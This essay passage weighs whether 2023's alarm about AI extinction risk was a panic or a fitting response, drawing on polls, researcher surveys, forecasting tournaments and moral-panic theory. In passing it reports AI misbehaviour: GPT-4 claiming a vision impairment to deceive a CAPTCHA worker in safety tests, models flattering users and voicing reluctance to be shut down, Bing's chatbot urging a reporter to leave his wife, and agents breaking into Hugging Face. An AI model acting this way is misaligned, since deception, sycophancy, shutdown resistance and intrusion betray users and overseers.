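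But the panic explanation predicts less if it allows for repeated panics. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of a fall followed by a larger rise within three years is 0.05 if 2023 was a single panic, 0.3 if AI is the kind of subject that produces repeated panics, and 0.4 if people were responding to events. Such a fall and rise would then favour the events explanation over a single panic by 8 to 1, but over repeated panics by only about 1.3 to 1. The repeated-panics explanation remains plausible, but it no longer predicts a lasting decline. Grady and Castro, for instance, would have to move their peak of fear to 2026 or later.

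The bubble explanation fits 2023 and 2024 better than the whole period. It correctly implies that worry about extinction would subside even while AI improved. It can also explain why an unknown researcher's resignation had more effect than years of essays, because a person giving up a well-paid job makes a better story than an argument does. Downs allowed for revivals, but expected them to be occasional interruptions in a long decline. The revival three years later, which drew in the heads of the leading companies, does not look like a brief interruption of a decline.

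The September polls cannot show whether the renewed worry will last, because pollsters took them while the story was still in the news. After the 2023 surge, worry about extinction faded, although worry about AI in daily life lasted. Pew's June 2026 survey came before the summer's incidents, so its next one will show whether they changed a figure that has been steady since 2023. If YouGov's extinction figure falls back towards 36 percent by late 2027 while similar incidents continue, the bubble reading will have been right a second time.

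## The case that people were responding to new evidence

Polls of the public give this explanation mixed support, since worry about extinction fell in 2024 while AI systems were improving fast. But most respondents see little of the evidence. AI researchers and experienced forecasters see much more of it, and members of both groups gave numerical estimates before and after ChatGPT's release, so we can check what they changed their minds about.

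People could have revised their beliefs about what AI systems can already do, how soon machines might match people at almost every task, or how likely a catastrophe is once such machines exist. Someone who knows nothing about AI can also revise their beliefs by learning what experts think. Each change calls for different evidence, and a person can make one without the others.

### What was new by the spring of 2023

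When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published the model's results on dozens of exams written for people. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the bar exam that most American states use to license lawyers, which OpenAI put near the 90th percentile of candidates. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had scored 213, near the 10th. GPT-4 also had odd failures, such as scoring 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, a maths contest for younger secondary-school pupils in which a blank answer sheet earns 37.5.

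Some of the successes were less impressive than they looked. The researcher Eric Martínez later argued that OpenAI's bar exam percentile seemed to rely on a February sitting, when many candidates are retaking the exam after failing. He estimated that GPT-4 scored at about the 62nd percentile among first-time takers, and at about the 42nd on the essays. The model had probably also seen many published questions during training. The programmer Horace He found that it solved all ten easy problems he tried from the contest website Codeforces that were old enough to be in its training data, but none of ten recent problems of similar difficulty.

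Memorisation cannot explain everything, though. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan, who was sceptical of the excitement, gave ChatGPT one of his own midterm exams and graded its answers a D. He bet that no AI would earn As on at least five of six of his exams before 2029. Two months later GPT-4 got an A on the same exam, and then an A on a different one.

Forecasts from before the surge show how surprising such results were. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, arranged a prize contest in which professional forecasters predicted scores on four AI tests. On MATH, a set of competition problems for secondary-school pupils, the best system then got about 7 percent, and the forecasters expected about 13 percent by June 2022. The best score that month was 50 percent, which they had not expected until 2025. On MMLU, the multiple-choice test of general knowledge,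 they predicted 57 percent and the best model reached 68. Their predictions for two tests of image and video recognition were much closer, so they had underestimated language models in particular. All this was public five months before ChatGPT's release, but hardly anyone outside the field noticed.

Developers also saw behaviour they had not intended. Microsoft confirmed in March that Bing's chatbot had been running on an early version of GPT-4 when it urged Kevin Roose to leave his wife. In December 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic had tested language models on large sets of questions, many written by other models. Larger models more often repeated users' opinions back to them. Training with human feedback, which companies use to make chatbots helpful, made some models more likely to write that they did not want to be shut down. These results were awkward because companies were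 relying on that training to make their models safe. But a model that has learned from human writing, including science fiction, may produce such sentences without acting on them.

The best-known example comes from GPT-4's safety tests. Before the model's release, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether it could acquire resources and copy itself. In one exercise, GPT-4 needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block bots. When a worker hired online asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. Newspapers repeated the story widely. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, found that a researcher had suggested the hiring website and passed the messages back and forth. The testers concluded that GPT-4 was ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources, so the overall result was reassuring.

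### What changed three experts' minds

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton told MIT Technology Review why he no longer thought that machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. The largest language models had at most about a trillion connections, compared with roughly 100 trillion in a human brain, yet GPT-4 knew far more than any one person. He inferred that its way of learning might be better than the brain's. He also noted that identical copies of a digital model can each learn something different and share it immediately, whereas people are slow to explain things to one another. He relied on an older argument for the danger, that more control would be useful for almost any task to a system able to choose its own intermediate goals.

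Yoshua Bengio explained on his blog in April 2023 that he had signed the pause letter because machines could converse well enough to pass for human sooner than he had expected. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes a later talk in which he said that researchers had thought AI would take "decades or centuries" but that it might take only a few years. In August 2023 he said that he had known the arguments about danger for years without taking them to heart, partly because scientists want to feel good about their work. If he is right about himself, his earlier calm was less rational than his alarm, the reverse of what happens in a panic.

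Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, changed his mind sharply within a year. In June 2022 he called GPT-3 clueless in The Economist because it had given earnest answers to absurd questions, such as one about the world record for walking across the English Channel. A year later he told an interviewer that newer systems had shaken some of his deepest beliefs. He had held that thinking requires loops in which a mind perceives itself, but GPT-4 seemed to do something like thinking even though signals pass through its network in only one direction for each word. He now expected AI to eclipse humanity soon, and found this terrifying. That same summer he published an essay in The Atlantic dismissing GPT-4's imitation of his own writing as hollow, so he had not changed his mind simply because its prose impressed him.

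These accounts are fairly good evidence that new systems changed some well-informed minds. Each man named particular facts, and the change was unwelcome to all of them, since Hinton and Bengio had helped build the technology and Hofstadter had spent his career on a rival idea of the mind. But they mostly described learning about capability and timing. Journalists also sought out these three because they had changed their minds, and other experts who saw the same systems did not change theirs.

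### Why other experts did not change theirs

Yann LeCun thought GPT-4 showed little about how soon advanced AI would arrive. Language models learn mainly from text, which in his view contains much less information about the world than a small child gets by looking and moving around. They choose one word after another, so small errors can accumulate, and he argued that they could not plan and understood the physical world less well than a cat. He also rejected the argument that advanced AI would be dangerous. He thinks people want to dominate others because they evolved as social animals, not because they are intelligent, and that engineers will give machines goals that keep them obedient. Models have since learned to complete much longer tasks, which weighs against his doubts about planning but not against his view of dominance.

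Mitchell objected to the tests themselves. After a Wharton professor reported that ChatGPT would have passed his business exam, she reworded one of the questions while keeping its logic, and the program got it wrong. Exams are useful for people because a student who answers one question can usually answer a similar one, but a language model may not be able to. Her objection was strong against the ChatGPT of early 2023 but is weaker against GPT-4's results on exams such as Caplan's, which were not on the internet.

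Other sceptics thought the new systems were a reason to worry less about the dangers of AI. In the classic stories, a machine causes disaster because it takes an instruction literally and doesn't understand what people really want. Language models understand ordinary requests quite well, and human feedback makes them more polite and cautious. The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in November 2023 that AI should be comparatively easy to control, because developers can inspect and adjust every part of a neural network, which nobody can do with a human brain. Critics reply that a system can know what people want without caring about it. The same evidence could reasonably have led someone to expect powerful AI sooner but worry less about its dangers.

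### How an earlier date raises the risk

The effect of timing is easy to work out. Suppose that someone thought in 2022 that there was a 20 percent chance of human-level AI within 20 years, and a 10 percent chance that such AI, if it came, would cause a catastrophe in that period. Suppose also that no other kind of AI could cause one. The total risk is

0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02, or 2 percent.

After GPT-4, this person raises the chance of human-level AI within 20 years to 50 percent but does not change their mind about the danger. The total becomes

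0.50 × 0.10 = 0.05, or 5 percent.

The risk is now two and a half times as large, although this person has learned nothing about whether AI is safe.

Whether the new estimate is warranted depends on how strongly GPT-4 indicated that human-level AI was near. Raising the chance from 20 to 50 percent moves the odds from 1:4 to 1:1, so language models as good as GPT-4 must have been four times as probable if human-level AI was near as if it was not. Hinton would perhaps have accepted a likelihood ratio of that size, while LeCun might have put it only slightly above 1. With a ratio of 1.5, the chance rises from 20 to about 27 percent and the total risk from 2 to 2.7 percent. If the same person raised the chance to 50 percent but came to agree with Belrose and Pope and cut the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 4 percent, the total risk would stay at 2 percent.

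The objection that fluent text is weak evidence of danger is therefore right but incomplete. People have overrated chatbots since the 1960s, when users of ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, felt that it understood them. Fluency alone should change our estimate of the date only a little, and our estimate of the danger hardly at all. But GPT-4 could also write working programs and solve problems that earlier models could not, which is more direct evidence about timing.

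Critics also point out that the arguments were decades old. The essay *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) traces them through I. J. Good's 1965 paper on machines that design better machines and a 1993 NASA symposium at which the writer Vernor Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Experts' worries also predate the surge. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed several groups of specialists in 2012 and 2013, for a paper since reissued as *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). The median respondent gave even odds of human-level machines around 2040 to 2050, and respondents on average saw about a one-in-three chance that the results would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

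Good's old argument starts from a machine that can outdo people at intellectual work. It gained force in 2023 because many experts came to expect such a machine sooner. Meredith Whittaker's remark that there was no new evidence was therefore wrong about capability, though much closer to the truth about danger.

### What AI researchers told surveyors

Katja Grace leads the longest-running survey of AI researchers. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, a page from her project AI Impacts, lists four waves since 2016. Almost all the 2023 questions were identical to earlier ones, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Respondents estimated when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, a stricter standard than most meanings of "human-level AI". They also estimated how likely an extremely bad long-run outcome was. Later waves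 also asked more directly about AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

| Survey date | Respondents | 50% chance of machines better at every task by | Median chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% (extremely bad outcome) |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 5% (extremely bad outcome) |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% (extremely bad outcome), 5% (extinction or disempowerment) |
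| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% (extinction or disempowerment) |

The expected date barely moved in the six years to 2022, then moved 12 or 13 years closer, depending on how one calculates the 2022 figure, in little more than a year. In 2019 an independent team questioned some of the 2016 respondents again, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports no significant change in their forecasts. Researchers' estimates do not seem to drift much in ordinary years, so the jump after summer 2022 needs an explanation, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 are the obvious candidates.

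Their estimates of danger did not rise. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the median chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed the same, while the mean fell from 14 to 9 percent and the share who gave it at least 10 percent fell from 48 to 38 percent. The question was about what will happen once the machines exist, so an earlier date alone should not change the answer. The steady median therefore fits a change of mind about timing, and the lower mean suggests that some researchers became slightly less worried about danger in the same year that the public grew more alarmed.

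We can make a rough estimate of how these two changes combine. If the chance of such machines rises in a straight line from zero in 2023 to 50 percent at the date each survey gives, it reaches about 28 percent by 2043 on the 2022 answers and 42 percent on the 2023 answers. With the median 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, the risk from machines built by 2043 rises from 1.4 to 2.1 percent, an increase of half. With the means of 14 and 9 percent, it is almost unchanged, going from 3.9 to 3.8 percent. Multiplying group averages is crude, because the people who expected early dates may not have been the ones who expected disaster. But even the higher result is a modest increase, much smaller than the change in press coverage.

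These surveys have serious weaknesses. Only 15 percent of the researchers invited in 2023 replied. Grace's team found an even-odds date of 2047 for machines being able to do every task, but 2116 for machines being able to take over every occupation, although the two questions mean nearly the same thing. Quoting only 2047 as the researchers' forecast ignores this discrepancy. Both dates moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, the later one by 48 years, so the direction of change is more reliable than either date. However, the survey also expanded from two conferences and journals to six in 2023, so part of the change might come from asking different people.

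Some critics object that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told the magazine that he had read the questions and declined to take part. AI Impacts responds in its *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, that about 95 percent of those who began the survey finished it, and that respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5 percent as everyone else.

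This last answer rules out the worry that activists produced the result, but it raises another. If people who have barely thought about the question give the same figure as the rest, and if the median was 5 percent both before language models existed in their present form and after GPT-4, then 5 percent may be what many people write when they mean "unlikely, but I can't exclude it". Such a figure would not change with new evidence in either direction. The separate 2019 survey found a median of 2 percent, which also suggests that these small numbers are imprecise.

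Grace's team published its fourth wave in September 2026, from answers given in December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that the median chance of extinction or disempowerment had doubled to 10 percent, and that the even-odds date had moved five more years closer. The mean rose less, from about 16 to 18 percent. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 when only a few respondents change their answers. Across all versions of the question, just 51 percent gave a chance of at least 10 percent.

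Researchers surveyed in late 2024 were somewhat more worried than a year before, although Americans' worry about extinction had fallen. We should expect this difference if well-informed people were responding to the evidence while the public followed the news. The researchers answered long before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so their answers cannot be a reaction to that summer's alarm. However, the response rate had fallen to 10 percent, and Grace's team thinks that researchers at the leading companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

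Estimates from inside the companies tend to be higher, but they come from volunteers. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews with twelve current and former employees, published by the non-profit Palisade Research in 2026. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50 percent, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 percent or more. Palisade acknowledges that it approached people through its own contacts and that members of safety teams were overrepresented.

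Researchers had also wanted more work on safety long before ChatGPT. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found that 68 percent of those surveyed in 2019 thought AI safety deserved higher priority, up from 47 percent in a similar survey in 2016. Portfolio gives 72 percent for the end of 2024. The two early surveys described safety slightly differently, but most of the increase seems to have come between 2016 and 2019, well before the surge in concern. Higher estimates of the risk did not produce agreement on what to do. In the latest wave, 34 percent of researchers were most optimistic about faster progress over the next five years, and 34 percent about slower progress.

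Part of the disagreement may come from what researchers have read. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that many were skilled in machine learning but had encountered few of the main ideas in AI safety. Only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that a machine with almost any goal has reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off. Those least familiar with such ideas were the least worried. This could be because reading the arguments made people worry, or because people who were already worried sought them out.

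### Forecasters before and after GPT-4

From June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They recruited 80 experts, many of them specialists in particular risks such as AI or nuclear war, and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting ordinary political and economic events. Participants forecast alone, then argued in teams, with prizes for accuracy and persuasive reasoning. At the end, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent and the median AI expert put it at about 3 percent, a gap that months of discussion had hardly narrowed.

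Some of the tournament's questions were about the near future and can now be checked. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. On four questions about AI tests, the organisers found that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to the outcomes that occurred, and experts 24.6 percent.

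The organisers did not find that the experts were also closer to the truth about extinction. Across all near-term questions, including those on other subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people who made better short-term forecasts did not hold systematically different views of long-run risk. The errors still mean that both groups should have moved their dates for advanced AI earlier. As in the worked example, that raises their estimate of near-term risk unless they also became less worried about the danger.

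To find out what evidence would bring the two sides together, Karger's group then held a longer discussion in 2023 between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The typical participant spent about 28 hours on it. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The most informative question they found was whether independent testers would report by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down, but the answer was expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap. The two sides mostly agreed about the next few years, and GPT-4 could not have settled their disagreement about how much trouble would follow in the longer run.

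Metaculus is a website where volunteers make public forecasts and earn points for accuracy. At the start of 2022, its users expected a "weakly general" AI, one that could pass a set of tests including a version of the Turing test, in the early 2040s. By that summer, after Google and DeepMind had announced several strong new models, the median date was around 2030 or a little earlier. Most of this change came before ChatGPT, when newspapers rarely discussed AI and extinction. The median date for a stricter standard of general AI, which includes some physical skills, moved from about 2040 in late 2022 to the early 2030s after GPT-4.

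The dates have changed little since. In July 2026 Metaculus's question list showed August 2028 for the weaker standard and October 2032 for the stricter one. The first is slightly later than users expected in spring 2023, perhaps because it requires specific tests that nobody has run on one system. If excitement had produced the early dates, they should have moved decades later as ChatGPT's novelty wore off. They didn't, although Metaculus users chose to take part and many were enthusiastic about AI from the beginning.

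Today's forecasts still differ widely. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey conducted in April and May 2026 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the tournament. Under a demanding definition of artificial general intelligence, and assuming it arrives this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Asked when an AI would succeed at least 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, superforecasters said 2028 and experts said 2030. In 2022 the superforecasters had expected slower progress than the experts, so they seem to have learned from their mistakes about AI.

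### What the public could have learned

In the same survey, ordinary Americans' median answer for the eight-hour tasks was 2037, seven years later than the experts'. Portfolio reports that in the institute's wider set of forecasts, the public expected less progress than experts on 71 percent of the questions. The public's worry therefore does not seem to come from overestimating how fast AI is improving. This counts against the hype reading and against the simplest version of the evidence reading, in which the public became worried for the same reason as Hinton.

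ChatGPT gave the public new evidence about AI, even though, as critics say, most people saw the chatbot and not the research. Someone who had last used AI as a voice assistant that could set a timer learned a great deal by asking ChatGPT to write a letter, even if researchers had known for two years that such models could do so. Because this was newer to the public than to experts, it was reasonable for the public to change its mind more. For most people the change was probably not about extinction, since the concern that lasted in Pew's polls was about AI in daily life.

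The public could also have learned what experts think, which was the purpose of the extinction statement. Anyone who had assumed that no serious scientist was worried had good reason to reconsider after seeing the signatures, whatever their weight as evidence. But YouGov's figures show no sign that this happened on a large scale. Concern about extinction was no higher in November 2023 than in early April, before Hinton's departure and the statement. The pause letter may have had some of this effect earlier, but YouGov has no figure from before the letter to test this.

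Chatbots may give a misleadingly narrow picture of what experts think. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the question from Grace's 2023 survey. Their median answer was 10 percent, and nine in ten fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, while the middle 90 percent of the researchers' answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. More capable models gave higher figures, but newer ones did not. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18 percent of their explanations, so Kauk thinks they were probably repeating what people had written. If so, treating a chatbot's 10 percent as new evidence would count the experts' opinions twice.

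## Judging whether the reaction was out of proportion

Between 2022 and 2023, experts' estimates of the danger from AI rose modestly or not at all, while newspapers wrote far more about it. The newspapers may have overreacted, or they may have paid too little attention before. Deciding which requires some idea of how much reaction the threat deserved, and sociologists have argued for forty years over whether people who allege a panic ever have such an idea.

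### Proportionate to what?

P. A. J. Waddington's *Mugging as a Moral Panic* (1995), a reprint of a 1986 paper, criticizes the study in which Stuart Hall and his colleagues called Britain's alarm about muggers a panic. Hall's team had argued from official statistics that crime was not getting dramatically worse. Waddington thought they had confused the rate of increase with its size. If robberies rise from 1,000 to 1,400 in one year and to 1,890 in the next, the rate of increase falls from 40 to 35 percent, but the number of extra robberies grows from 400 to 490. His other objection, which applies to any charge of panic, was that Hall's team had no criterion for how much concern a given amount of crime would justify, so they could not distinguish a panic from a "sober, realistic appraisal".

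Garland's *On the concept of moral panic* (2008) makes the objection more general. Anyone who calls a reaction excessive must have some idea of a fitting one, but analysts rarely state or defend theirs. Disputes over proportion are also hard to settle because people react to possible harm and threats to their values, as well as to harm that officials can count. Garland still thinks that, with good data, researchers can often measure how big a problem is, although they will go on disagreeing about how much moral concern it deserves.

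One of his examples is Philip Jenkins, the author of several books on moral panics, who set out to show that people exaggerated the problem of child pornography on the internet. Jenkins found so much of it that he tried to raise public concern instead. He could correct his mistake because the material existed and he could look for it. Nobody can look for evidence of a human extinction that has not happened, so sceptics and believers who start from a mistaken assumption about AI risk may never discover the mistake.

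The sociologist Erich Goode, who drew up the five criteria with Nachman Ben-Yehuda, replied to such critics in *Moral panics and disproportionality* (2008). He points out that some of them claim nobody can compare a threat with the concern about it, then contradict themselves by claiming that the American alarm over LSD in the 1960s was proportionate. Goode himself compares one harm with another. Alcohol damages unborn children and makes some drinkers feel invincible, but in the 1960s it caused far less outrage than LSD. In 1967 the journal Science published a poor study linking LSD to chromosome damage, and the study became national news. A careful refutation in 1971 received much less attention.

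This comparison can show that a reaction was disproportionate without an exact estimate of the threat. It works for LSD because doctors could count the victims of both substances. Extinction from AI has no victims to count, and neither do the dangers most like it, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that kills everyone.

### The indicators applied to 2023

Goode and Ben-Yehuda suggested several signs that a reaction is out of proportion: campaigners exaggerate or invent figures, people fear harms that do not exist, people ignore other threats that are equally bad or worse, or concern rises and falls while the threat stays the same. Critcher (2008), in *Moral Panic Analysis*, describes a clear case of the first sign. In the early 1980s, American campaigners claimed that 1.5 million children went missing every year, and concern declined after 1985 as reporters began to challenge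 the figure.

At least one harm reported during the 2023 surge had not happened. In June, newspapers reported that an AI-controlled American military drone had killed its operator in a simulation because he kept stopping it from attacking its targets. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who had told the story at a conference in London, then explained that the simulation was a thought experiment that nobody had run. Other stories exaggerated real events. For example, GPT-4 did deceive a hired worker, but with more help from a researcher than most reports suggested. Goode regards atrocity stories like these as a clue to panic. But the main warning was about harm from future systems, and nobody could show in 2023 whether that harm would happen.

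There is less evidence that people ignored worse threats. The extinction statement named pandemics and nuclear war, and Americans ranked AI only fifth among nine possible causes of extinction. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters and domain experts both thought AI was more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction by 2100. But the superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity, so someone who cared about all large disasters could reasonably say that AI received too much attention in 2023.

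Changes in concern are harder to interpret. The fall in worry about extinction during 2024 fits the last sign, because AI systems were improving at the time. Waddington's distinction between a rate and a size helps in interpreting the rise in early 2023. A sixfold increase in articles would be excessive if newspapers had already been giving the subject about the right amount of space, but it might have brought coverage up to a sensible level if they had almost ignored it.

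Stanley Cohen later wrote a book about denial, the failure to react to something that deserves a reaction. Garland places denial and moral panic at opposite ends of a scale. A society can move quickly from denial towards a fitting response, which would look like panic to someone who saw only the change. Yoshua Bengio described this kind of change in himself when he said he had known the arguments for years without taking them to heart.

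### The claim about half of AI researchers

The best example of an exaggerated figure in 2023 was the claim that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction from AI. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, of the Center for Humane Technology, used it that spring in their talk "The AI Dilemma". They then based a New York Times essay on it, written with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, in which they asked readers to imagine boarding a plane that half of its engineers thought had a 10 percent chance of crashing.

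The "half of AI researchers" figure came from one question in a 2022 survey, in which Katja Grace's team asked for the probability that human inability to control future advanced AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The team contacted 4,271 researchers and received 738 responses, but put this question to only some of the respondents. Melanie Mitchell found that 162 people had answered it and that 81 of them, about 2 percent of the researchers contacted, gave a probability of 10 percent or more.

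The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* (2023) reports that the journalist Kara Swisher challenged Harris by telling him the number came from a single question with around 150 responses, and that he answered that nobody should trust one survey. According to the article, he used the figure in the New York Times weeks later. However, the article gives conflicting dates for the talk, so it is unclear whether he had heard Swisher's objection when he wrote the essay.

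The comparison with a plane was also misleading. Aircraft engineers work from tested designs and records of past failures, while the researchers were guessing about machines that nobody had built. A different sample of respondents was asked a broader question, about AI causing extinction or disempowerment in any way, and their median was 5 percent, lower than the median for the narrower question. A narrower event cannot be more probable than a broader one that includes it, so the gap suggests that the answers were noisy or depended heavily on the wording.

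Harris, Raskin and Harari did not invent the figure, and other data gave them some support. On the other catastrophe questions in the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the share of respondents who put the chance at 10 percent or more ranged from 38 to 51 percent, depending on the wording. "Between a third and a half of those who replied" would have been a fair summary. But the three left out the low response rate and the speculative nature of the question, which made weak evidence look as reliable as an engineer's report.

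Critics of the people warning about AI exaggerated too. The Daily Beast's article claims that Eliezer Yudkowsky called for "theoretical nuclear strikes on server farms", when he had written about destroying a rogue data centre by airstrike. One inflated claim is not enough to prove a panic, whether about AI or about the people giving the warnings.

### Did talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

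Critics also argued that fear of a distant catastrophe drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. This would make the reaction disproportionate even if the distant danger were real. In Scientific American in 2023, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna asked policymakers to rely on sound research about actual harm, and gave Microsoft's "sparks" paper on GPT-4 as an example of company research that should not guide policy. A Nature editorial that June urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI posed risks today.

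Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives distract readers in this way. Their three headline experiments ran between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate harms, or about its benefits, and a control group read none. To keep the style uniform, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

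The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They also slightly raised ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, though the second increase could easily be due to chance. In every group of the third experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to cause them.

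One result from the second experiment points the other way. People who had read about catastrophe thought that immediate harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for multiple comparisons. The third experiment, which was larger and asked each participant about every statement instead of one chosen at random, found a small, insignificant rise of 0.11. The experiments count against a strong distraction effect but do not rule out a weak one. Hoes likewise told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" reducing alertness to present problems.

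The experiments cannot show what happened in ministries and foundations, where limited time and money can force a choice between two concerns that a reader could hold at once. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating chatbots as people, the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' priorities remain an open question.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks the distraction argument into premises. According to the argument, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, allows companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. These effects are then supposed to draw attention away from present harm.

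Swoboda and colleagues find little support for any of the four. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than talk of extinction does. Executives were influential in many industries long before anyone discussed AI risk. Joe Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and lost jobs, and Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes around the time he vetoed SB 1047. Swoboda and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found steady or growing interest in AI ethics after 2022. They accept that there are some trade-offs. For instance, removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent a loss of control.

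This is good evidence against the claim that politicians forgot present harms. It is weaker evidence against the more modest claim that they would have done more about those harms if nobody had been talking about extinction. For example, interest in AI ethics could have grown by 20 percent when it would otherwise have grown by 50 percent. Uuk also works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, although readers can check the argument without relying on him. Legislators did not always accept the warnings, either. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and insisted that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

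Crowding out seems most plausible in philanthropy, given the half-billion dollars that Weiss-Blatt traced to work on extreme risks. But donors who mainly want to save as many lives as possible might otherwise have paid for malaria nets. Funding work on extreme risks could therefore have been a mistake without taking any money from AI ethics.

### What the threat would justify

Cost-benefit analysis is one way to answer Waddington's question about criteria. When American officials judge a safety rule, they put a dollar value on each death they expect it to prevent. The Department of Transportation used about $13 million in 2023, a figure based on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. The superforecasters' median estimate of extinction risk by 2100 in the tournament was 0.38 percent, which implies an average of about 1.3 million deaths among 335 million Americans.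 The domain experts' median was 3 percent, which implies about 10 million.

Valued at $13 million each, these deaths come to about $17 trillion and $131 trillion. Officials give less weight to future benefits, including preventing future deaths. If the risk is spread evenly to 2100 and the discount rate is 2 percent a year, the totals roughly halve.

We can compare these amounts with what people spent in reaction to the concern, and with what a six-month pause would have cost had it happened. Britain committed an initial £100 million to the body that became its AI Safety Institute, and Congress provided up to $10 million for the American one in 2024. Adding Weiss-Blatt's half-billion still gives less than $1 billion, so $2 billion is a generous allowance for all spending, including companies' own safety work. If mature AI would add $2 trillion a year to American output, and the pause delayed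 all of it by six months, the pause would have cost about $1 trillion.

| Assumed chance of extinction by 2100 | Value of removing the whole risk | Share of the risk that $2 billion of spending must remove to pay for itself | Share that a $1 trillion delay must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (a confident sceptic) | $0.2 trillion | 0.9% | more than all of it |
| 0.38% (superforecasters' median) | $8 trillion | 0.02% | 12% |
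| 3% (domain experts' median) | $65 trillion | 0.003% | 1.5% |

The actual spending was easy to justify at either of the tournament's median estimates of the risk. At the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, it had to remove only about one part in 4,000 of the risk to be worthwhile. Anyone who thinks it was a waste must believe either that the danger is far smaller than superforecasters thought or that the work achieved practically nothing. The second is possible, because nobody has measured how much testing models or writing safety protocols reduces the chance of extinction. The work could even have increased the risk if the warnings made companies race faster, as some critics suspect.

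Whether the pause was justified depends much more on the probability. To justify it, someone who accepted the superforecasters' figure would have to expect a six-month delay to remove an eighth of all the risk through the end of the century, which is hard to believe. At the experts' figure, the delay would have to remove about one part in 65, and a reasonable person might think that shared safety rules could do this. For the confident sceptic, the pause would not be justified even if it worked perfectly. All three could apply the same method to the same letter and disagree about whether it was out of proportion.

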